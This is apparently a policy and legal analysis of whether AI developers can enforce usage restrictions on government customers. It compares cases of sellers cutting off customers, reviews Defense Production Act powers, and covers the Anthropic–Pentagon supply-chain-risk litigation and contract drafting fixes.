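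Tillipman notes that under an other transaction agreement, the developer has only the termination rights it negotiated. OpenAI has not published its termination clause, and the details could determine whether the right is useful. If the Pentagon had 30 days to correct a violation, for example, an office that had listed the people at a protest could delete the list on day 29 and leave OpenAI with no grounds to end the deal. The clause might also require OpenAI to keep the service running while the two sides argued about what "intentionally" means.

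Tillipman points out that terminating a contract means withdrawing the technology altogether. Even with a generous termination clause, punishing one office would mean taking OpenAI's model away from everyone who uses it under the agreement, including people who translate manuals or schedule repairs, and OpenAI would lose the revenue. The Pentagon knows this, so it has little reason to believe a threat to terminate over a single breach. A threat to suspend one office or one feature would be more credible because the developer would lose less by carrying it out.

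### Why an installed model keeps running

A model is a large file of numbers and the software that runs it. Once a copy is on the customer's servers, the customer can run it without the developer. Ending the license makes further use unauthorized but doesn't stop the model from running. If the customer kept using it, the developer would again have to go to the Court of Federal Claims and seek money under copyright law.

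Software companies sometimes avoid this problem with a license key that expires, or with a program that has to contact the seller's server every few days. Neither works well on an isolated military network, because the customer controls the computer's clock and the program cannot reach the seller. A military buyer would also have good reason to reject either mechanism, since it could fail during an operation or an enemy could learn to trigger it.

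The developer of an installed model can still withdraw its engineers and refuse to deliver the next version. These steps have almost no effect in the first week. The pressure on the agency grows as the installed model falls behind newer ones, which now happens within months, but by then the agency may have bought a different model.

A developer that hosts the model itself can cut off a customer in minutes by canceling its accounts. OpenAI's classified service would probably be harder to cut off. The computers on a classified network are in guarded facilities, and OpenAI has not explained whether it could shut down the service without help from the Pentagon or a cloud company.

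No AI developer is publicly known to have ended a government contract because the government violated a use restriction. Sellers of other products have tried to enforce such restrictions, with mixed results.

### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance archive

The closest case to a hosted AI model is Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to cut off part of its service to an Israeli military intelligence unit. Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products after employees and outsiders raised concerns. It conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to do another, and the two reviews included interviews with dozens of employees. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken its terms of service. It also admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or in the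 government cloud that other companies ran for Israel.

On August 6, the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this. On August 15, the company began a new review with the law firm Covington & Burling.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the result in a September 25 message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Because of its privacy commitments, he wrote, the company never looked at the customer's stored files and instead examined its own financial statements, emails and other business records. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions and continued its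 cybersecurity work for Israel.

Billing records were enough to justify action once Microsoft knew what to look for, so a developer may not have to read a customer's confidential data to act on a breach. But even though Microsoft ran the servers, it needed journalists to tell it where to look. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

The cut-off came 50 days after the Guardian's article and may have been too late to have much effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported, in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services.

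### A contract that rules out suspension

Amazon might not be able to do what Microsoft did. Amazon and Google have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a contract called Project Nimbus, which runs for an initial seven years. The Wire reports that, according to leaked finance ministry documents that include a finalized version of the contract, the two companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use violates their terms of service. They also cannot suspend or withdraw access over such a violation, according to the Guardian's account as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. These terms apply to security services and military units as well as civilian agencies.

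The Guardian, as quoted by Dawn, explains that a step like Microsoft's would count as discrimination against the Israeli government and expose Google and Amazon to financial penalties and a lawsuit. The Israeli finance ministry said that the companies were bound by "stringent contractual obligations" and refused to discuss the confidential terms. Google and Amazon have denied evading any legal obligations, but mainly in response to a separate allegation that they agreed to secretly warn Israel about foreign court orders.

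If the reports are accurate, the companies' usage policies barely restrict this customer. Israel would have foreseen that the companies might cut it off, and obtained a promise that they wouldn't before it handed over its data. The Pentagon could ask AI developers for the same promise, and a developer competing for a large contract might agree. The Pentagon would not need the promise from a supplier already subject to GSA's rule against suspending service during a dispute.

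### Spyware and phone-unlocking tools

Makers of surveillance tools often say that their government customers may use the tools only against criminals and terrorists. Paragon, an Israeli-founded company that sells spyware called Graphite, had terms that forbade targeting journalists and activists. On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp disclosed that it had disrupted an attack that used Paragon's spyware against about 90 users. One of them was Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage.

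The Guardian reported the following week that Paragon had ended its contract with Italy over a breach of its terms, but an Italian minister then told parliament that nobody had terminated the contracts. In June, Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered Italy a way to check whether someone had used Graphite against Cancellato, and that it had ended the contracts when Italy declined. Italian officials said they had refused because the check would have exposed secret work, and a parliamentary committee said the decision to end the contracts was mutual.

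The committee found that Italian intelligence had lawfully used Graphite against activists who help migrants, but it found no evidence of use against Cancellato. It also reported that Graphite's logs are stored on the customer's server, where Paragon cannot read them and the customer cannot delete them. The logs therefore helped parliament, but not Paragon, check how the intelligence services used Graphite. Paragon could still act without proof, apparently because its contract or its position as a supplier allowed it to withdraw when the customer would not cooperate.

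Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells police forces equipment that unlocks phones and copies their contents. In December 2024, Amnesty International reported after a forensic investigation that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's products to unlock the phones of Serbian journalists and activists, and had then installed spyware on them. Cellebrite announced in February 2025 that it had stopped the use of its products by the "relevant customers" in Serbia, which it did not name.

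Publicity alone had not stopped the practice. Amnesty later found that the Serbian authorities had used a Cellebrite exploit on a student activist's phone on December 25, nine days after its report came out. Cellebrite has more leverage over its customers than the developer of an installed AI model does. Its equipment needs updates to unlock new phones, because phone makers keep fixing the flaws it exploits, whereas an old model can still sort names and addresses without them.

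### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX operates the Starlink satellite internet service, so it can limit a customer's use by changing the network itself. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink after the Russian invasion of 2022. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using the service to control drones. She said that SpaceX had never intended Starlink for offensive use. The company did not ask a court or wait for a dispute procedure before acting.

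Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has confirmed that he refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to turn on Starlink coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered existing service switched off in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in fall 2022, leaving troops without communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

These events are the best evidence for the Pentagon's view that a supplier should not be able to interrupt an operation. A company may misjudge a battle it cannot see, and soldiers may die as a result. They also show how hard it is for a customer to replace a unique product, since Ukraine kept using Starlink after the restrictions. The US government responded by buying Starlink service for Ukraine itself to make access more certain, and the Pentagon confirmed its contract with SpaceX in June 2023.

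### Drugs for executions

Drug makers faced a problem more like that of a developer whose model is already on a customer's network. Several forbid the use of their drugs in executions and tell distributors not to sell to prisons, but they cannot disable the drugs once a prison has them. Two companies went to court in the summer of 2018.

Nevada planned to execute Scott Dozier on July 11 with the sedative midazolam, made by Alvogen. The company said it had told the state it did not allow this use, and that Nevada had hidden its purpose when it bought the drug from the distributor Cardinal Health. A state judge, Elizabeth Gonzalez, blocked the use of the drug hours before the scheduled execution. In September she found that Alvogen was likely to win and issued a longer-lasting order. Nevada never executed Dozier, who died in prison in January 2019.

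Nebraska planned to execute Carey Dean Moore on August 14. Fresenius Kabi, a German company, believed Nebraska had obtained at least one of the company's drugs through an unauthorized seller. Nebraska would not name its supplier, so the company based this belief partly on the vial sizes in state records. A federal judge, Richard Kopf, refused to stop the execution. He considered the threatened damage to the company's reputation speculative and gave more weight to Nebraska's interest in carrying out its law. The state said it could not replace its drugs, which were close to expiring. An appeals court upheld his decision on August 13, and the state executed Moore the next morning.

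The facts of the two cases were similar, but Alvogen had better evidence about how the state had obtained its drug. It could show that Nevada knew about the ban and bought the drug anyway, which weakened the state's claim to be an innocent purchaser. Fresenius Kabi could prove much less because Nebraska kept its supplier secret. The judges also disagreed about whether harm to a drug maker's reputation was serious enough to justify a court order. An AI developer suing a federal agency could not count on getting an order as Alvogen did, because the courts that hear federal contract claims generally award only money.

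Manufacturers' restrictions made lethal injection harder to carry out. Some states responded by using drugs mixed to order by small pharmacies, or by passing laws that keep suppliers' names secret. Alabama began executing prisoners with nitrogen gas in January 2024.

### The cases compared

| Seller and customer | Who discovered the use | Did the seller control the service? | What the seller did | Did the customer find a substitute? |
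|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200, 2025 | Journalists | Yes | Disabled some storage and AI services | Apparently; it reportedly moved the data within days |
| Google and Amazon, Nimbus contract | No breach confirmed | Yes, but the contract reportedly bars suspension | No known action | It did not need one |
| Paragon and Italy, 2025 | WhatsApp | Partly; Italy held the logs | Ended the contract, by its own account | Not public |
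| Cellebrite and Serbia, 2025 | Amnesty International | Partly, through licenses and updates | Stopped use by some customers | Not public |
| SpaceX and Ukraine, 2022–2023 | Not public; SpaceX runs the network | Yes | Restricted coverage and drone control | No; it kept relying on Starlink |
| Alvogen and Nevada, 2018 | The state disclosed the drug | No | Sued and won a temporary ban | Not for that execution |
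| Fresenius Kabi and Nebraska, 2018 | The company, from state records | No | Sued and lost | It did not need one |

Sellers that controlled the service could cut off a customer themselves, but those that had handed over a physical product had to go to court. Controlling the service did not guarantee that a seller would detect misuse. Microsoft, Paragon and Cellebrite all acted after outsiders had published evidence of it.

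The table leaves out breaches that nobody noticed and those that sellers noticed but quietly tolerated. Dividing the number of public cut-offs by the chance that a breach leads to one gives a rough estimate of the total number of breaches. For example, if there were five cut-offs, outsiders discovered half of all breaches, and sellers acted publicly on half of those, the chance would be 25%, implying 20 breaches. If outsiders discovered only 2% and sellers acted publicly on a fifth of those, the chance would be 0.4%, and the same five cut-offs would imply 1,250 breaches. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth, so a list of successful cut-offs cannot show that use limits usually work.

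The known cases are also probably the kinds of misuse that are easiest to discover. Spyware leaves traces on the victim's phone, which WhatsApp and Amnesty could examine, and an execution has a date and a court record. If an office used a model to list the people at a protest, their phones would show nothing unusual, and they might never learn that the list existed.

### How the government could compel supply

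The customers in these cases were foreign governments or American states. If a developer cut off the Pentagon, its own national government might be able to order it to continue. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had become very dependent on Claude. If Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration planned to use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

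The government would need special powers to keep using a service that the developer hosts, or to get new versions of a model, but it would hardly need them to keep running a model already installed on its network. The most likely source of those powers is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the law against Anthropic.

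The Defense Production Act's main power to compel companies is in Title I. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes two very different uses of it. One is the priority order, which the government regularly issues to put its purchases, including software and IT services, ahead of other customers' orders. Under such an order, a developer with too few chips to serve everyone would have to serve the Pentagon first.

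The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has seldom used it otherwise, so courts have said little about its limits.

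The government could therefore order a developer that had ended its contract to accept a new one for the same service. Deliberately disobeying such an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Rozenshtein thinks a company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order temporarily, which the court might do within days.

The government could also send the order to the cloud company or prime contractor that hosts the model. The Act protects companies from liability for damages caused by complying with an order. If Anthropic sued a partner for running Claude after the license ended, the partner could use the order as a defense.

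### Whether the Act can remove a use limit

An order to keep supplying a model would not automatically remove the developer's use limits. The government would probably argue that Claude without its usage policy is the same product on different terms, since the model would not change. Anthropic could reply that the policy is part of the service it sells, and that it offers no one a version without the two bans.

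The regulation on priority orders helps the developer somewhat. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject an order if the buyer will not accept its "regularly established terms of sale" or if the company does not supply the item requested. A use limit is more likely to count as a regular term if the developer applies it to every customer. Anthropic could point out that even its looser military policy had always contained the two bans. But the Commerce Department could override this objection, or the government could instead use the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks its broad wording tilts the argument somewhat in the government's favor. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, told him that neither side had "a slam dunk".

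The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine favors the developer because it makes courts doubt that Congress used ambiguous words to give the executive a vast power. The government would answer that the Act plainly exists to direct private industry. This answer works well for an order to deliver more of an existing product, but less well for one that decides how the military may use AI.

The president may also have to make findings about scarcity. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I requires him to find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Access to a model would be hard to call scarce when several competitors offer theirs for any lawful use. However, the statute requires these findings for orders that control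 a material's general distribution in the market, and the government could argue that an order to one developer does not do that.

The government would find it much harder to force a developer to retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government demand products that a company does not make. The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. But the FBI relied on a weaker statute, so the comparison does not settle the question. A developer could also argue that a retraining order violated the First Amendment by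 making it express values it rejects, but courts have not decided whether training a model is speech.

No court has ruled on these questions for an AI model. The Associated Press article *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* reports that some experts said using the Act this way would be unprecedented. The uncertainty gives the government leverage, because a developer has to consider possible criminal penalties and the cost of a lawsuit before it ends a contract.

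### The Act's expiry date

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed on September 30, 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress later revived them, and a defense law in December 2025 moved their expiration date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The few provisions that do not expire include the liability protection for companies that obey an order.

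The current extension appears to come from a temporary funding law, which took effect as law on September 2 (Kristen Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). The text that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released in August includes a section extending the Act. The neighboring extensions run to December 11, 2026, so this one probably does too. The executive branch is still preparing to use Title I. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on December 4, sets procedures for orders concerning energy supplies.

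A House bill would extend the Act until 2031 but allow the president to use Title I only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, and nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. The new condition might not protect a developer for long, since the president declares national emergencies himself and dozens are usually in force at once.

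## What happened when Anthropic insisted on its limits

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its use limits or to ban the company as a supply chain risk. He chose the ban. The court records from the lawsuits that followed are the best evidence so far of what a developer can lose by defending a use limit.

### From the first talks to the ultimatum

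Pentagon users had worked under Anthropic's two bans since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody at the Pentagon had treated the bans as a security risk during that time, and Anthropic's government customers had praised Claude. This changed during the GenAI.mil talks in the fall of 2025 because Anthropic would not drop the bans.

Amodei negotiated for Anthropic and Emil Michael for the Pentagon. At a meeting on December 4, Anthropic offered exceptions to its limits. By Michael's account, using them would have required calling the company in real time. The offer made the limits more flexible, but it also gave the Pentagon one of its best arguments. Commanders can plan around a flat ban, but a ban with exceptions may leave them waiting for a company's answer. In March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational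 decision chain", and he later explained that he meant the exceptions.

The private talks stayed polite. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to. But both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

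Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or invoke the Defense Production Act. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

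### The orders of February 27 and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phaseout for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced a company that sold office software to both the Army and Anthropic to drop one of them.

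Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told in an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon followed. Most of these agencies had no part in the argument about weapons and surveillance.

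The Pentagon wrote its justification after the posts. Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk from Anthropic on Monday, March 2, one business day later. Hegseth signed two formal designations the next day, each under a different statute, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

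Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that the email is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. She thought the government might well have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company. If so, the designation was partly a bargaining tool.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26 and made her final ruling on August 27. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation and upheld it on September 25.

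| Government action | Whom it affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Every federal agency | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, February 27 | Every company that did business with the military | Lin struck it down, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, March 3 | Suppliers for the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin struck it down |
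| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, March 3 | The Pentagon and contractors that used Claude in work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1 |

### Why one designation fell and the other survived

Congress passed the law behind section 3252 because it was worried about attacks on military computer systems through suppliers. The section covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic met this definition because its contract terms gave it "an operational veto". The district court rejected that argument because Lin read the statute as aimed at hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

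Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes as rarely used. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, insert unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt its use. The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for such a risk, relying on Claude's built-in refusals and the dispute over its use in a military operation.

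The words "otherwise manipulate" can be read more narrowly. They end a list of hostile acts, so Congress may have meant them to cover only similar acts. A safeguard that a company discloses to its customers is not very similar to sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

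The judges had shown their disagreement at the hearing in May. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach.

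In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, but said the difference was trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". On that reasoning, the Pentagon could exclude any developer once officials stopped trusting it. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, expresses much the same worry in the title of *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

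### Free speech, notice and milder measures

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, which violates the First Amendment. Hegseth had complained in his post of the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years.

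The D.C. Circuit majority decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum fits this account because it offered Anthropic a way to avoid the designation. But the government told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, and accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed that fear.

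The disagreement affects how publicly other developers can argue for a use limit. Under Lin's ruling, the government may not punish them for arguing in public. But even Lin did not recognize a constitutional right to keep the limit in a contract, and a developer that refused to drop one but kept its refusal private would have a much weaker free speech claim.

Lin also found that the government should have warned Anthropic before labeling it a security risk. The company could then have explained that it cannot access a model already in use, which would have resolved Michael's main concern. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. But in Anthropic's own case, the D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterward were enough. Section 4713 lets an agency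 delay notice when national security is at urgent risk. Anthropic did object, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

Both statutes require the Pentagon to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar told the D.C. Circuit. Swingle answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly, although it gave itself months to remove the product. The government had a better answer in California, where it argued that ending its own purchases would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Claude had reached classified networks through such products. But Michael's memo did not mention this problem, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

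She also found a problem with how the Pentagon had made the decision. Its regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who had a different job, wrote it himself while negotiating with the company.

### What has happened since the rulings

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, and by November 20 the court had apparently not decided whether to do so. Morse predicts that it will, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Granting the rehearing would ordinarily set aside the September judgment, but the Pentagon's designation would remain in force in the meantime unless the judges suspended it.

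The government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the case at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What the courts did not decide

Anthropic did not accuse the Pentagon of breaking either limit, and neither lawsuit was for breach of contract. The judges reviewed how the government had treated Anthropic for refusing to change its terms. They did not decide whether any agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, what "mass" means, or whether a court would enforce the ban. The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic could protect its interests by suing for breach of contract, but nobody has tested how a suit over a use limit would end.

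Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Lin called this undisputed, and her March order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Even if Anthropic won before the full D.C. Circuit, it would only regain the right to compete for contracts, and the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" in every one.

The September ruling also makes it riskier for a developer to enforce a limit that an agency has already accepted. The majority treated a dispute over what Anthropic's contract allowed as evidence that Claude was a security risk. If a developer asks whether an agency's list of protesters breaks their agreement, it might therefore give the agency a reason to exclude the developer. Lin, by contrast, wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions".

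### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth argued that military decisions belong to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Unlike a president who misuses the armed forces, Amodei cannot be voted out. If every supplier could impose its own conditions, the rules for a military unit would depend partly on which company's software it used. A new chief executive could also demand different conditions when the contract was renewed.

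The government also feared that a supplier's limits could endanger an operation. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of military operations failing because "overly constrained" AI models shut down. Suppose hundreds of drones attack a base, and the only way to respond in time is to let a model choose targets without human approval. If the officers obeyed a contract that forbids this, people could die, and the officers would have no time to ask Anthropic for an exception.

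Anthropic answers that Claude was not reliable enough for such work. If Anthropic was right, a model that chose the targets might shoot down friendly aircraft, and the ban would protect the people on the base. The Pentagon could have tested Claude and disputed this, but Hegseth said he objected to the company having any say.

Amodei wanted to keep two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, but he did not claim a general right to supervise the military. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He was also willing to help the Pentagon replace Claude. A company that refuses to sell its product for one purpose does not stop the government from using another product for it. Officials of an elected government had also worked with these limits for two years and could choose not to renew the agreement.

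The word "veto" is more accurate once the military depends on a product. During the six months the Pentagon allowed for replacing Claude, a limit on Claude's use could restrict what the military was able to do. Anthropic's offer to help with the transition reduced this problem but did not remove it.

The democratic objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's ban on surveillance than to its ban on autonomous warfare, because the company had different reasons for each. The warfare ban rested largely on what the model could do safely. Manufacturers often set limits of that kind, such as the maximum load for an aircraft, and few people consider them undemocratic. The surveillance ban also had a technical basis, since Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. But the company's main reason was its view that existing law had not caught up with AI.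 That is a political judgment, and Congress has a much better claim to make it than a software company.

Still, the "any lawful use" rule came from Hegseth, not Congress. The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker one for a ban on Anthropic's sales to the rest of the government or an order that private companies stop dealing with it.

### How competitors weakened Anthropic's position

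Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that he had "many other vendors to choose from" and that they had never raised its concerns. OpenAI and others then made deals with the Pentagon. Whatever protections those contracts contain, the Pentagon did not have to accept Anthropic's limits to get a capable model.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether other developers insist on the same limits. Suppose Claude is worth $50 million a year more to the Pentagon than the next-best model, but the Pentagon would pay $80 million a year to be free of Anthropic's limits. It would switch to the other model. If every other developer insisted on the same limits, switching would not free the Pentagon from them, and doing without an advanced model might cost it $1 billion a year, so it would probably accept the limits.

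No developer can bring about that second situation alone. A developer that refuses loses the contract, and its refusal protects nobody if a competitor takes the work. Developers could agree to refuse together, but that might violate antitrust law. Some of the competitors' employees did support Anthropic in court. According to the D.C. Circuit, the fifteen outside briefs on Anthropic's side came from filers including employees of OpenAI and Google, former military leaders, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. The government received one outside brief. The briefs did not change what OpenAI and Google were selling to the Pentagon.

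Anthropic had more leverage when it offered something its competitors lacked. In April it announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and shared it with government partners. The district court recounts that Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on it. According to news reports around that time, the NSA had begun using Mythos, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic's products a security risk. This helped Anthropic in court, where Lin cited it as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, but it did not persuade the Pentagon to lift the designation.

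### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The threatened losses were much larger than the value of Anthropic's own Pentagon agreement. The company told the district court that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers with Pentagon ties. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the $200 million ceiling of its July 2025 agreement and about 1,000 times the amount HigherGov lists for that agreement.

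Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to choose a high figure, although Lin noted that the government had not rebutted it. The estimate also assumed that no court would intervene, but Lin blocked most of the measures within a month, which should have prevented much of the damage.

By then, more than 100 businesses had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, though that work had nothing to do with weapons. In September, Anthropic was still saying that the Pentagon's designation had cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation ahead of a planned stock market listing, Reuters reported.

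Contractors may avoid Claude even where they are allowed to use it. During the California case, the Justice Department described the section 3252 designation fairly narrowly. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system. But Lin has struck down that designation, and the government's assurances did not cover the one that survived. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that does a lot of Pentagon business has little reason to take the risk if another model meets its needs.

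Anthropic also gained customers, partly from the boycott of OpenAI. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue and rising valuation as evidence that the measures had not hurt the company. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. The growth also does not show how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute.

Anthropic would need a very large number of new subscribers to replace the threatened losses through subscriptions alone. At $20 a month, it would take about 8.3 million additional subscribers for a full year to bring in $2 billion. A good reputation may also attract business customers and employees, but that effect is hard to separate from the popularity of Anthropic's newer models.

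Other developers have to consider that they could be treated similarly. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors. If a developer believes that complaining about a broken use limit carries a 10% risk of losing $2 billion, its expected loss is $200 million. It would have to weigh that against what it could win from the agency in court. Bitmanagement received $154,400 after years of litigation against the Navy.

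## Changes that would make a use limit enforceable

A developer will seldom complain about a breach if complaining puts billions of dollars at risk. The most useful contract changes therefore prevent or reveal a breach before the developer has to accuse the government of anything. Some of these changes need only better drafting, but others need the Pentagon's cooperation or an act of Congress.

### Better contract terms

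Precise definitions help at almost every stage of enforcement. Suppose a contract defined mass surveillance as any search that names more than 100 people who are not already under investigation. A filter could flag such searches, an agency lawyer could recognize one before it was run, and a judge could rule on one without settling a question of national security law. The definition would also have to count related searches together, or an office could avoid the limit by searching for 100 people at a time.

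Definitions also make it safer for a developer to end a contract. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, describes the risk that OpenAI could terminate its Pentagon deal, lose in court and owe very large damages. If those damages were $500 million, a 20% chance of losing would have an expected cost of $100 million. A clearer clause that cut the chance to 2% would reduce that to $10 million.

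A contract could also require the agency to disclose its legal analysis before a sensitive use begins. For example, OpenAI would learn how the Pentagon interprets "intentionally" before an office used its models to list the people at a protest. Agencies guard their legal opinions closely and would probably refuse. The contract could instead include a short statement of how the agency interprets each limit, which would provide much of the benefit and reveal less.

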